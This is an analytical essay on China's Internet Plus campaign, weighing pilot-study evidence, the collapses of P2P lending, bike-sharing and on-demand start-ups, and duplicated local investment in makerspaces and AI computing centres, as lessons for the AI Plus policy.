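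Wang and Zhang also used an instrument, the ruggedness of each city's terrain, because cables cost more to lay in hilly places. This raised their estimate from 0.10 to 0.38. Terrain is a doubtful instrument because hilly cities differ from flat ones in many other ways that could affect a company's technology. The instrument in the county study cut the estimate by more than three-quarters, while this one nearly quadrupled it. Both sets of researchers took the change as support for their original finding, which suggests that the robustness checks in these papers are not very demanding.

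### The study of Internet Plus itself

In *An Empirical Study on the Promotion of "Internet +" in China's Industrial Structure Upgrade* (2022), Lei Yu tried to estimate the effect of the whole campaign using data for 30 provinces from 2009 to 2019. Yu concluded that Internet Plus had significantly promoted industrial upgrading, the shift of an economy towards more productive industries.

Wang and Zhang note that difference-in-differences needs a group the policy did not affect, which they had for the broadband pilots. The State Council addressed the 2015 opinions to every province, so Yu had no such group. Yu instead scored each province's internet development and tested whether upgrading after 2015 was greater in provinces with higher scores. The estimate is 0.527 points of upgrading for each point of internet development. By that estimate, a province one standard deviation above the average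 internet score gained about 0.15 points more than an average province, on an upgrading index that averages 3.25.

This is a difference between provinces that all had the policy. If both cities in the example had been in the pilot, the calculation would still give 20 million yuan, but that would be how much more one pilot city gained than the other. The 40 million that each gained would cancel out, and the policy might have caused all of it or none. Yu's model likewise removes whatever happened in every province at once. The campaign may not have caused the remaining difference either, because anything else that favoured well-connected provinces after 2015, such as the growth of finance and technology companies in the big coastal cities, would also produce it.

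Another problem is that the internet score's ten ingredients include GDP per person and urban incomes, while Yu calculated the upgrading index from output per worker. A province with a growing economy will therefore tend to rise on both measures even if the internet did not contribute to the growth. Yu also measured the score every year, so after 2015 it may reflect the campaign's effects as well as the conditions that existed before it.

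Two of Yu's checks make it somewhat less likely that the 0.527 estimate just reflects an older trend. The relationship became significant only after 2015, and a placebo test gave an estimate of -0.026, close to zero. But no check can make up for the lack of a comparison group, so the estimate does not measure what Internet Plus caused. At most, it shows that richer and better-connected provinces pulled further ahead after 2015.

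Researchers can also study a national policy by comparing industries. Wang, Sun and Xiao's *Industrial Policy and the Rise of China's Strategic Emerging Industries* (2022) measured how strongly central documents supported each strategic emerging industry and related that to the productivity of listed companies from 2011 to 2020. The study found a positive effect, which was larger in industries that were new everywhere than in those where foreign companies had a head start. That might be encouraging for AI, but ministries probably write most about industries they already expect to grow, and Wang, Sun and Xiao concede that isolating the effect of any single policy tool is a "painful task".

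### Why pilots usually look successful

The choice of pilot sites is a problem in other policy areas too, not only in e-commerce. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) examines 633 policy experiments that central ministries had begun since 1980. More than 80 percent took place in areas that were better off than the ones left out. Local governments also spent almost 5 percent more on the policy area during the trial, especially where officials had strong hopes of promotion, but spending did not rise in this way when the policy went national. Officials seldom cancelled a failed pilot openly and usually just stopped extending it.

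An estimate from a pilot therefore tends to combine the effect of the policy with the effects of a favourable site and unusual effort by its officials. Difference-in-differences can remove a fixed advantage, such as a city having always been richer, but it cannot remove the effect of extra spending that begins with the pilot. The demonstration counties were poor, an exception to the general preference for prosperous sites, but the ministries still did not choose them at random.

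Pilots also overlap. Wang and Zhang acknowledge that China has run hundreds of city-level schemes, for solar power and electric vehicles among other things, and that they did not account for the ones running at the same time. Cities with ambitious mayors may well apply for several. Yang, Hao and Meng credit the demonstration-city scheme with 4.1 percent more GDP in those cities, and *How digital economy lead to low-carbon development in China?* credits the same scheme with a 4.1 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions. Both effects could be real, or demonstration status may mark cities with capable governments, which would do better than others on almost any measure.

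Listed companies are a narrow sample because they are larger and better financed than most Chinese businesses, and Wang and Zhang left out those in danger of being delisted. Among the rest, they found a significant effect only for private companies, for technology-intensive ones and for those in the eastern region. We can therefore learn very little from their results about firms like a family-run factory in Henan, which a campaign to transform every sector most needs to reach.

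Few of the pilot studies report no effect. A researcher with public data on some 280 cities can try different outcomes, years and control variables, and a clear effect is generally easier to publish than a finding of no effect. Couture and colleagues had less freedom because they registered their main outcomes in October 2016, before the follow-up survey. That is a good reason to give their finding on incomes more weight than several positive estimates from pilots.

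### What the campaign added, and how to read a rise in AI use

The evidence suggests that the campaign had a modest effect on a market that was growing anyway. Subsidised delivery helped some households in villages that parcel companies had not served, and the demonstration counties may have added about 1 percent to rural incomes. Faster broadband may have led some companies to invest in technology a year or two earlier. None of the studies shows that the campaign caused most of the growth in online retail, which tripled between 2015 and 2020.

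These studies also do not show that the campaign caused little of that growth. If the call from Beijing changed what investors and founders expected nationwide, as Sheehan believes, a comparison between provinces would miss the effect, because it would have reached every province. We can say only that the parts of the campaign economists could test had small effects, and that the part they could not test might have had a larger one.

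The same difficulty applies to AI Plus. CNNIC's figure for the share of the population using generative AI more than doubled during 2025, but the State Council released its AI Plus document only in late August. Beijing had already been promoting AI for years, which may have contributed to the growth, but so did better and cheaper models. Again, there is no province outside the campaign to compare against, and usage figures cannot separate these causes.

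Economists will probably soon compare cities with and without AI pilot bases and find gains. Those estimates will deserve as much skepticism as the e-commerce estimates, particularly if they rely on how often companies mention AI in annual reports. Local governments could produce better evidence cheaply. Chongqing, for example, is offering vouchers for computing power. If more companies apply than the city can fund, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare how much the winners and losers use AI agents.

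The villages trial also suggests that offering a service, even with a subsidy and someone to help, is not enough to get most people to use it. Alibaba paid for the transport and provided a person to help, but purchases levelled off within two to four months of a terminal opening, and about 85 percent of households did not use it. An agent on a phone is much easier to reach than a terminal in a village shop, so a larger share of people should end up using it.

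The government's 70 percent target for 2027 is a level of adoption, and it comes with no estimate of what adoption would be without the campaign. China could therefore reach it mainly because phone makers put agents on every new handset, or miss it even though AI Plus had sped up adoption considerably.

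## Case histories of platforms that grew fast and collapsed

The pilot studies measured gains in output, income and trade, but they were not designed to detect losses from platforms that attracted huge numbers of users within two or three years and then failed, often across the whole country at once. Peer-to-peer lenders, dockless bike-sharing companies and on-demand service start-ups all had some official encouragement in the Internet Plus years, but the government's share of the responsibility for the losses varied widely.

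### Peer-to-peer lending

A peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platform matches savers with people or small firms that want to borrow. In its original form, the platform provides information about the borrower, and the lender bears the loss if the borrower defaults. China's first platforms opened in 2006 and 2007, and the industry took off in 2013, so Internet Plus did not create it.

Chen, Deakin and colleagues (2021) interviewed executives, lawyers and officials in Hangzhou, Shenzhen and other cities for *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation*. They trace the demand for P2P lending to gaps in the banking system. State-owned banks lent mostly to state companies and other large firms and paid savers very little. In 2015 interest on P2P loans was around 10 percent, against about 20 percent for private loans outside the banks, so the platforms could offer both savers and borrowers a better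 deal.

In July 2015 the State Council supported online lending and wanted officials to steer venture capital and private equity towards internet finance. It generally sought to lower barriers to entry for new online businesses as far as possible and supervise companies once they were operating. Later that month ten agencies issued guidance on internet finance. Borst's *China Sets the Rules for Internet Finance* lists its six goals, which included fewer administrative approvals and easier access to venture capital and stock listings. The banking regulator was to supervise online lending but had not finished writing the rules.

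Beijing Review (2015) reported that 419 platforms had already run into difficulties in the first part of 2015, 7.5 times as many as in the same period of 2014. An official in Wenzhou told Chen and colleagues that the regulator still knew little about what the platforms were doing.

The number of peer-to-peer lending platforms peaked at 3,500 in November 2015, according to Caixin's *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn't Be Possible* (2018). Regulators later put the peak at 5,000 or 6,000, but they were probably counting every platform that had ever opened. *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China* (2022), by the economist Yangguang Huang, records 6,292 closures.

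Huang blames the collapse mainly on platforms' guarantees to repay the principal themselves if a borrower defaulted. Platforms competing for savers began offering these guarantees in about 2012, and by 2016 almost all of them did. A platform that gives this guarantee goes beyond matching savers with borrowers and takes on the risks of a bank without a bank's capital or supervision.

A Shenzhen executive told Chen and colleagues about a large platform that charged borrowers 30 percent a year and paid lenders 10 percent. If such a platform lends 100 million yuan for a year, it should collect 130 million and owe 110 million, which leaves 20 million for staff, marketing and bad loans. If borrowers repay nothing on 16 percent of the loans, it collects about 109 million and cannot pay its lenders in full, even with no other costs. It can hide the gap by paying old lenders with new lenders' money,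 but only while new money keeps arriving.

Ezubao made hardly any real loans. Ding Ning, an entrepreneur from Anhui province with no financial training, launched the platform in July 2014 and promised returns of 9 to 14.6 percent. A former executive later told investigators that Ezubao had invented 95 percent of its borrowers, according to Macau Daily Times' *Company accused of fleecing investors of USD7.6 billion* (2016).

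Ezubao looked official. It held its annual meeting in February 2015 in the Great Hall of the People, a government building in Beijing, and it advertised on state television just before the main evening news. In July 2015, the month the State Council issued its opinions, the central government's website published an interview with Ding about life as an entrepreneur. Rauhala (2016) interviewed Kang Weiwei for *Ezubo scam*. Kang, a cautious 32-year-old who had stayed out of the stock market, wanted a safe place for £52,000 from the sale of a family flat. The television advertisement convinced her because she thought "the government is behind it."

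Police shut Ezubao down in December 2015. According to Asia Times, it had taken 59.8 billion yuan from more than 900,000 people and still owed them 38 billion, an average of about 42,000 yuan each. A Beijing court sentenced Ding to life in prison in 2017. Rauhala could not establish what ties Ezubao had with the authorities, but officials had done nothing to correct the impression that it had their support.

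In August 2016 the banking regulator issued binding rules that banned platforms from taking deposits or guaranteeing repayment and capped what an individual could borrow from one platform at 200,000 yuan. Platforms also had to register with local authorities and keep customers' money in a bank. A Shenzhen lawyer said registration there seemed to need approval from seven departments. The city's rules also excluded the small banks that had been holding platforms' money cheaply, and the big banks charged about ten times as much. Chen and colleagues conclude that the requirements were so confusing and changed so often that platforms could not in practice register.

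Lending kept growing anyway, to a peak of 2.8 trillion yuan in 2017. Then lenders lost confidence. A platform's reserve fund was usually small, so a few defaults could use it up, and lenders who suspected this rushed to withdraw before others did. Between June and August 2018, 243 platforms failed and people protested in the streets. Huang lists seven that collapsed in July alone, each with more than a billion yuan unpaid. One of them, Caogen, owed 9.7 billion yuan to 130,000 lenders.

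The government then gave up on cleaning up the industry and closed it. The number of platforms fell from 29 at the end of June 2020 to 15 at the end of August, three at the start of November and none by the middle of that month, according to China Banking News. In August 2020 the head of the banking regulator said investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan ($115 billion), according to Bloomberg's *China’s Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*. By February 2021 police had recovered about a tenth of that amount. Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) put the recovered assets at more than 80 billion yuan.

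Fraud explains only part of the collapse. Owners ran off with the money in 19 percent of the closures in Huang's records, and regulators investigated possible fraud in another 6 percent. In more than half, the owner closed the business or it stopped operating. Regulation also mattered. The legal scholars Huang and Wang (2021) write in *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China* that the industry's disappearance was "not really due to business failure", and they criticise how central and local authorities divided the job of regulating it. In Britain and the United States, the industry survived with a few large platforms that did not guarantee repayment.

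Local politics also seems to have affected when platforms failed. He and Li (2020), in *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, found that owners of failing platforms were much less likely to abscond shortly before a major political event, and that absconding and bankruptcy became more likely afterwards. The pattern was stronger for platforms with political connections and in provinces whose officials had close ties to the central government. Some officials may have delayed failures until a more convenient time, which would have given lenders longer to put money into doomed platforms.

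Private founders built most of these platforms, and private owners committed the frauds. But the government encouraged the business, let anyone enter it without a licence and left it without specific rules for about a decade. State money also backed a growing number of platforms, as did venture capital, according to *P2P lending in China* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018).

### Dockless bike-sharing

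Bike-sharing companies let people unlock a bicycle with a phone and leave it almost anywhere afterward. They have no docking stations to build, so a company can enter a city by putting bicycles on the pavement. The State Council had supported the "sharing economy" in 2015, but its examples were ride-hailing and home rentals, not bicycles.

The bike-sharing companies Ofo, backed by Alibaba, and Mobike, backed by Tencent, each raised about $1 billion, according to Fortune's *China's Bike Sharing Bubble Goes Bust* (2017). An interviewee told Fortune (2019) that investors pushed the companies to expand faster than their rivals without calculating when they would break even. Everyone assumed that the company with the largest market share would eventually make money.

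By the transport ministry's count, 77 companies entered the bike-sharing business, and together they put out some 23 million bicycles in 2017, according to Yicai Global's *Over 25% of China Bike Sharers Exited Market in 2017*. On the busiest day people took 70 million rides, or about three per bicycle. More than 20 of the companies had closed or left by the end of the year. One was Bluegogo, which raised $58 million in February and collapsed in November. Its chief executive wrote in a public letter that he had been "filled with arrogance".

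The central government's main endorsement came late, in August 2017, when the transport ministry and nine other agencies issued guidelines asking cities to make room for shared bicycles in their traffic planning. *China issues bike-sharing guidelines as complaints rise* (2017) describes the guidelines as the latest official vote of confidence, but they also called for tighter control of parking. State media had praised the industry as one of China's great modern inventions. Dozens of companies had already entered the market, so neither the guidelines nor the praise explains why they did.

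Local governments supported bike-sharing mostly by tolerating it, and then they restricted it. Guangzhou banned new bicycles in late August 2017. Beijing followed on 7 September, when 15 companies had 2.35 million bicycles on its streets and riders were blocking subway and shopping mall entrances with them. Ten other cities, including Shanghai and Shenzhen, took similar steps, according to Caixin's *Beijing Puts Brakes on Shared Bikes* (2017). These limits dealt with crowded pavements, but customers also faced a separate risk because the companies held their deposits.

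Ofo asked early users for a refundable deposit of 99 yuan and later users for 199. The industry had 221 million users at the end of 2017, according to Georgetown Law's *Bike Sharing in China*, or roughly ten for every bicycle put out that year. At Ofo's lower rate, a company with ten depositors per bicycle would hold nearly 1,000 yuan in deposits for each bicycle. The deposits were in effect an interest-free loan from customers, who could ask for their money back at any time.

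Smaller companies failed first. Xiaoming stopped operating in March 2018 after collecting about 800 million yuan in deposits from more than four million people. It had refunded 80 percent and could not pay the rest, according to Yicai Global's *Bike Sharer Xiaoming Faces Liquidation Following Court Ruling*. Ofo raised no new money after March 2018. That December, hundreds of customers went to its Beijing headquarters to demand their deposits back, and others joined an online queue that soon reached 11.7 million people. South China Morning Post's *Bike-sharer Ofo has nearly 12 million users waiting for deposit refunds* calculated that the company owed them at least 1.16 billion yuan.

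By July 2019, nearly 16 million people were waiting for the bike-sharing company Ofo to refund deposits totaling between 1.6 and 3.2 billion yuan, according to Lu's *Chinese Bike-Sharer Ofo to Need 12 Years to Refund* (2019). That month a court found that Ofo could not pay its debts. One scheme offered customers their deposits back if they bought more than $200 worth of other goods. By one estimate, refunds later slowed from about 20,000 a day to about ten, at which rate paying everyone would take more than 4,000 years. The daily figures come from a customer who followed the queue and is quoted in The China Project's *15 million former Ofo users still waiting for their deposit refunds*.

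In May 2019, the transport ministry and five other departments said companies should in principle stop taking deposits and required those that continued to keep the money in supervised bank accounts, Sixth Tone reported. The same rule two years earlier would have protected Ofo's customers. The government regulated deposits too late, but private investors created the oversupply. Ofo's customers each lost the price of a few meals, far less than in P2P lending, where some Ezubao customers lost the proceeds of selling a home.

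### On-demand services

In 2015 people in large Chinese cities could use their phones to order a car wash, a manicure or a massage at home, often for much less than the service cost to provide. Investors called this business "online to offline", or O2O, because an app brought customers to services in the physical world. In the 2015 opinions, the State Council asked for services combining online and offline business in food, entertainment and household help.

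The money came from elsewhere, and much of it arrived before the policy could have had any effect. Chinese venture deals reached $34 billion by early December 2015, more than double the 2014 total, and China Daily (2016) attributed the surge partly to the money investors had made when Alibaba went public. Reuters' *China's O2O tech, today's 'unicorns', tomorrow's 'unicorpses'* (2015) lists sovereign wealth funds and state-owned enterprises as backers alongside the technology companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, venture capitalists and private equity, so the state was one investor among several.

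The companies spent much of this money on discounts. Car-washing start-ups charged as little as one yuan, according to Quartz's *A Chinese CEO's mysterious disappearance*. Guagua, which outlasted its rivals, charged at least 29 yuan, and its founder said even that did not cover its costs. If Guagua's costs were typical, a rival lost more than 28 yuan on every one-yuan wash. Pengpai Car sold washes for 9.9 yuan and hoped to earn the money back on other services. It closed in April 2016, and TechNode's *Here's what you can learn from China's biggest startup failures of 2016* (2017) listed it among the year's notable failures.

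Discounts attracted customers, and start-ups used their customer numbers to raise more money. New investors could not easily tell how many of those customers would pay full price, and the companies had little reason to find out. The cycle stopped when funding became scarce in the second half of 2015. Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi and a prominent investor, said the market had gone from "crazy hot" to "insanely cold" within the year.

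Shequ001, which delivered groceries from supermarkets, was worth 2 billion yuan in 2014 and had more than 2,000 employees in March 2015. By December fewer than three dozen were left, and nearly 400 former staff were demanding unpaid wages. One of the remaining employees told Reuters, "We just wanted to build the market, so we burned through our money." Hundreds of O2O start-ups had failed by then.

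The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the United States. Homejoy, a house-cleaning app, steeply discounted customers' first cleaning, but too many never came back. It closed in July 2015 after spending about $35 million of its investors' money. A subsidy bubble can therefore form without a national campaign, although the campaign may have made Chinese investors more confident.

### The common sequence

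Starting a company was easy in all three businesses. P2P platforms needed no licence before 2016, and a Shenzhen lawyer pointed out in 2018 that they still faced no minimum capital requirement. An O2O start-up often needed only some cash and a working app. Bicycles cost more, but investors were competing to pay for them.

O2O companies then grew by offering cheap washes, and P2P lending platforms by guaranteeing repayment, though neither could afford to keep doing so. Much of the demand was for the discount or the guarantee rather than for the service itself. This was hard to see from outside while money was coming in, so the most reckless companies could look like the most successful.

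When O2O start-ups failed, their investors and employees bore most of the losses, and customers had usually benefited from low prices. P2P lenders and bike-share riders were more exposed because the platforms held their money. P2P users also put their personal data at risk. Interviewees told Chen and colleagues that companies stole or sold data, and that weak data protection had helped financial technology companies grow. The government proposed a comprehensive data protection law only in late 2020, as the last P2P platforms were closing.

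The 2016 rules on P2P lending also came after the losses, eight months after Ezubao collapsed, and the deposit rule came five months after the Ofo queue. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the State Council had chosen to let companies in first and supervise them later. Strict rules could make things worse when they arrived. Chen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the P2P rules may have encouraged some borrowers to default, in the hope that their platform would fail before it could sue them.

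The AI Plus document shows some of the same tolerance. The State Council asked for better "trial-and-error and fault-tolerant" management of AI applications, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. But regulators took less than a year to issue guidelines on AI agents, compared with about ten years to issue binding rules for P2P lending. The faster response may lower the chance of a similar collapse, depending on whether the guidelines cover agents that handle people's money and data.

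### Whether the survivors justify the failures

The usual defence is that nobody could have known in advance which platforms would work. Geopolitechs names Meituan in restaurants and Didi in taxis as typical results of Internet Plus, and hundreds of millions of people now use food delivery and ride-hailing. If finding such companies required investors to fund hundreds of bad ones, the country may still have come out ahead. The transport ministry estimated that even bike-sharing had cut the cost of traffic congestion by 16.1 billion yuan. Wang (2019), in *Never mind the bike-sharing fiascos*, argued that the wider sharing economy was still growing well.

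This defence works best for O2O. Venture investors knew that most of their bets would fail, and the survivors came directly out of the competition. In 2015, after investors tired of paying for companies to compete with each other, Didi merged with Kuaidi and Meituan merged with Dianping. Meituan later bought Mobike. But in 2015 the survivors had not shown that they could make money. Jixun Foo, a venture investor, told Reuters that consolidation would show whether they ever would.

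The defence is much weaker for P2P lending. No platform survived as a P2P lender, although some became licensed online lenders or found borrowers for banks. Lenders like Kang, who thought she was choosing something safe, had not agreed to fund an experiment. The experience of Britain and the United States also suggests China could have learned whether P2P lending was useful while allowing far fewer platforms and banning guarantees from the start. For bike-sharing, the defence holds for investors' money but not for customers' deposits, because companies could have tested the business just as well with the deposits in a separate account.

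Case histories cannot show how often fast-growing platforms fail. Writers choose Ezubao and Ofo because their collapses were spectacular, and they rarely cover apps that earned modest profits. Reuters reported "hundreds" of failed O2O start-ups, but without the total number of start-ups, this doesn't give a failure rate. The transport ministry's figures show that more than a quarter of bike-sharing companies failed in one year, but the market was at its most overcrowded that year. In P2P lending, every platform closed or changed its business, partly because the government decided to end the industry.

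Even a reliable failure rate would need to be compared with the rate in countries without a campaign, where many start-ups also fail. The cases are better evidence of how platforms fail and who loses money. They provide little evidence of waste by governments, such as public facilities that several cities built but few people used. That waste left idle buildings and equipment rather than unpaid lenders.

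## Utilisation figures and official warnings on duplicated investment

When local governments waste money on start-up offices or data centres, they usually end up with working buildings that few people use. Much of this waste comes from duplicated investment, in which many localities or firms build more of the same kind of facility than is needed. The most direct measure of this waste is the utilisation rate, the share of a facility's capacity in use.

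### Why localities build the same things

Officials' hopes of promotion are one reason, because large physical projects are the easiest achievements to point to. According to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, local governments judge computing projects by the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical computing power. Companies that might rent the machines care about the cost of running a model on them, but an official can meet all the government targets before a project has any customers.

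Each locality also wants its own tax base, because if a company rents desks or servers in the next city, that city collects the taxes. Land sales used to bring in much of local governments' revenue. In *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* ("Local Governments' AI Plans Should Avoid Favouring Investment over Consumption"), Sheng Songcheng, Wang Heng and Long Yu (2026) argue that many local governments now hope AI will replace property, and that this hope is an illusion. A centre with a thousand AI chips needs only a few dozen people to run it and, unlike a new flat, does not lead anyone to buy furniture or appliances.

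Beijing's signals reach every city at once. Huxiu cites a count of cities' five-year plans for 2026 to 2030 in which 119 cities named AI and 257 named the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. China has 293 prefecture-level cities.

Sensible local choices can add up to a glut. Suppose ten cities all know that their region needs three computing centres. Only a city that builds one has a chance of winning the customers, and its mayor gets the credit when it opens. If all ten build one, the centres will run at 30 percent of capacity on average, even though every city judged total demand correctly.

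### Start-up spaces

The clearest case under Internet Plus was the makerspace, a shared office where startup founders rent cheap desks and get advice and introductions to investors. The State Council and its ministries issued 22 documents on entrepreneurship between 2014 and the summer of 2015, according to the China Association for Science and Technology (2016). In February 2016 the State Council's office called for makerspaces to be built faster, with help from public budgets and tax breaks (Science and Technology Daily, 2016). The next month Li Keqiang promised in his work report that mass entrepreneurship and Internet Plus would multiply each other's effects.

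Localities responded quickly. At the end of 2015 China had 2,530 technology incubators and 2,345 makerspaces, more than any other country, according to China Youth Daily (2016). Qiao Huijun, who founded a workshop for hardware start-ups, had seen whole streets of them, and described an event at a Shenzhen incubator where so few founders came that the organisers offered nearby workers free boxed meals to fill the room. Two Shenzhen incubators closed early in 2016.

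By December 2016 Shanghai had more than 500 makerspaces, and over 80 percent of them had received government support, according to Hurun's white paper *上海市众创空间发展白皮书* (2017). Yangpu district had more than 60. Kankan News reported that most of Yangpu's makerspaces made their money by subletting desks, and it repeated a common complaint that many makerspaces depended on subsidies. But the district reported that 31.4 percent of its start-ups survived, compared with about 20 percent nationally, in a paper that its own science commission helped publish.

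The number of makerspaces kept growing despite talk of a glut. In October 2016 the science ministry endorsed another 839, on top of 498 from two earlier rounds, as Jiang (2016) reported in *China's maker spaces enjoy fast development*. The national total rose from 4,298 in 2016 to 8,000 in 2019, according to Sun Defeng and Murakami Naoki's *中国における起業の大衆化と「衆創空間」*, a Japanese study of the policy. Demand may have caught up, or subsidies may have continued. It is not possible to tell which from these totals, because they do not show how many desks were occupied.

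### E-commerce parks and industrial platforms

Local governments built e-commerce parks in much the same way. These parks house online sellers and the warehouses and services they need. In 2018 Guangdong gave nine counties and districts 5 million yuan each for rural e-commerce. All nine had the same list of projects, including a park, a public service centre and village service points, according to an evaluation for Guangdong's commerce department. A shared list makes duplication likely, because a county gets no credit for using a neighbour's park instead of having its own.

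Hunan's commerce department graded 11 counties in a similar national programme and rated nine of them good or excellent, according to its notice on the 2021 demonstration counties. The other two scored 60.4 and 61.4, just above the bottom category, which is for scores below 60. Outsiders cannot tell from such grades how much of a park is in use.

The Ministry of Commerce set out to grade its 112 e-commerce demonstration bases on their 2019 results and to drop the weak ones. Some bases covered a whole city or district, with e-commerce firms scattered across it, and the ministry told these to pick one area for assessment. An occupancy rate would have meant little for them, because they were designated areas more than buildings.

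Industrial internet platforms also multiplied. The industry ministry counts at least 340 influential ones, and since a factory has little reason to join several, many of them must be competing for the same customers.

In December 2015 the National Audit Office (2016) examined how localities were carrying out policies on entrepreneurship, among other things. Its summary of the year's findings on idle projects gave railways, water works and public housing as examples, but not start-up spaces, though auditors might have been expected to find idle ones.

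### Computing centres under AI Plus

The AI Plus counterpart is the AI computing centre, a data centre for training and running AI models. Sheng and colleagues cite a survey by Science and Technology Daily's website that found nearly 150 in operation in November 2024 and nearly 400 under construction or planned. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* ("Making 500 AI Computing Centres Useful and Profitable") (Guo Jin, 2026) reports that more than 500 were running by the end of June 2026. Huxiu adds that nearly 400 more are on the way, the same number as in 2024, so the figure may come from the older survey.

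Small places have planned such centres too. Huxiu counts 458 tenders for them in 2024 and mentions Dong'e, a county in Shandong that planned to spend 1.5 billion yuan on one.

Sheng and colleagues estimate, without giving a source, that government bodies and their financing companies make up about 35 percent of the investors. Guo instead divides the market by operator, using categories from a state research institute. The three national telecoms companies have 28 percent, public cloud companies 25 percent and specialist computing firms 22 percent, which leaves about 25 percent for local state-owned platforms. Both estimates can be right, since a city can pay for a centre and let a company run it. The telecoms companies are also state-owned, so the state, broadly defined, runs about half the market.

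Beijing has made the borrowing easier. In December 2024 the State Council's office allowed local governments to use special bonds, which they issue for particular projects, as initial capital for computing equipment, and raised the ceiling on this use of bonds from 25 to 30 percent.

### Where the 30 percent figure comes from

Writers who say these centres are half empty usually quote an average utilisation rate of about 30 percent. One source of the figure is an estimate by the AI research institute of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Sheng and colleagues cite the estimate without giving its date or method.

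Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, also estimated utilisation in a 2026 conference talk, which Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) describes. Zhang multiplied capacity on paper by 0.6 for how fast the chips run compared with their specification, and by 0.5 for how fully customers load them, which gives 0.3. Huxiu concluded that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power is wasted through idleness. But idleness explains only part of the loss, because a fully loaded centre would still reach only 60 percent on this formula. The 0.5 reflects too few customers, and the 0.6 reflects poor engineering. Tencent sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to stress how badly other centres run.

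The third figure is more clearly defined. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology estimated that AI centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8 percent. A card-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so 3.8 billion card-hours equals roughly 430,000 chips running all year. Huxiu puts China's demand for domestic AI chips alone at over 4.2 million, apparently for a single year. The academy's figure therefore probably covers only part of the country's computing, and it may leave out chips that the big internet companies use themselves.

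The case figures in Sheng and colleagues' article are lower still. In a centre of about a thousand chips in a western city, equipment filled less than half the racks, and the installed servers ran at under 30 percent utilisation. Multiplying the two gives less than 15 percent of what the building could deliver, and the centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. A similar centre in the east used fewer than half its racks and ran its servers at under 40 percent. The western case comes from the Science and Technology Daily investigation, apparently the one with the November 2024 count. Two articles repeated the case in July 2026, but it is probably more than a year old.

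Some commentators have claimed that 80 percent of China's data centres are idle. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), which calls the idea of a simple glut false, traces this claim to a JPMorgan report that mentioned an estimate of "up to" 80 percent. That estimate covered data centres of every kind, from ordinary web hosting to supercomputers. Guancha also lists five things people may mean by utilisation: racks with equipment in them, machines switched on, chips under load, useful training work done, and capacity that paying customers have bought. Ordinary data centres have equipment in about 58 percent of their racks, according to a consultancy that Sheng and colleagues cite, but this figure doesn't measure how hard the machines work.

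Growing use of AI agents could have made all these figures out of date. AI models in China processed about 100 billion tokens (small chunks of text) a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. Guo, writing in late October 2026, still gave a utilisation rate of 36.8 percent, the same as the academy's figure for 2025. If the centres have filled up during 2026, these averages would not yet show it.

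### Idle chips and a chip shortage

While many centres look for customers, the largest companies cannot get enough computing power. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no chips in its cloud servers were idle, and Chinese companies are renting capacity in Southeast Asia. According to Guo, centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are running at close to full load and have sold their new capacity in advance, while most centres with lesser-known chips are idle because customers would have to adapt their models to hardware with little software support.

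Location matters as well. Guo compares each region's share of AI computing power with its estimated share of demand:

| Region | Share of computing power | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% |

Utilisation also varies with size and ownership. Among centres with about a thousand chips, the best reach 60 to 85 percent utilisation, while most state-owned centres and those in western China reach 25 to 45 percent. Guo blames local governments that build computing centres and wait for tenants, as property developers do, when customers want a finished service.

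The share of China's AI computing power that is idle is probably smaller than the share of centres that are idle. More than 80 percent of that computing power is in eight national hubs, according to TMTPost's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* (2026). Ulanqab, a hub city in Inner Mongolia, had about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025 and has since attracted so many technology companies that its running and planned capacity is about 12.5 gigawatts. A few hundred small centres elsewhere could be nearly empty without changing the national total much, though the loss would still be serious for the counties that borrowed to build them.

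### Warnings, then and now

Beijing warned against duplicated investment from the start of both campaigns. In the closing lines of the 2015 Internet Plus opinions, it told localities to stop the practice, but in 2016 it urged them to build makerspaces faster, and the number of makerspaces nearly doubled over the next three years. The commerce ministry's plan to drop weak e-commerce bases did more to discourage duplication because a locality could lose its title, but the plan came about five years into the campaign.

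The NDRC has warned more often during AI Plus. In August 2025, the month the State Council issued the AI Plus document, the NDRC promised to stop localities from rushing into new industries together and then abandoning them together. Late that year it said too many similar humanoid robots might come onto the market and squeeze out research, and it repeated that warning in August 2026. Beijing Daily (2026), which listed the three warnings, complained that some places had built industrial parks before there was any industry to fill them.

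The NDRC's other messages weakened these warnings. At the August 2026 briefing, it also promised to build a system for collecting data from working robots and to support companies developing AI models for them, according to Global Times's *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). The industry's revenue rose 24.5 percent year on year in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026). In a speech two months before the briefing, the head of the NDRC promised more computing networks and the full rollout of AI Plus, along with a crackdown on destructive competition. A mayor could reasonably interpret all this as encouragement to build while being careful about appearances.

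In the first seven months of 2026, the number and value of data-centre contracts worth at least 100 million yuan both rose by more than 18 percent from a year earlier, according to TMTPost's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个* (2026). Some of these data centres are for companies short of capacity, so the increase is weak evidence that localities ignored the warnings. The NDRC has also tightened its rules on where developers can put large new centres.

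The strongest step came on 9 October 2026, when the Communist Party and the State Council issued guidelines on "new productive forces", the official term for advanced technology and industry. Under the guidelines, officials responsible for major losses from blind investment would be held accountable, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). They also called for more computing power and the full implementation of AI Plus.

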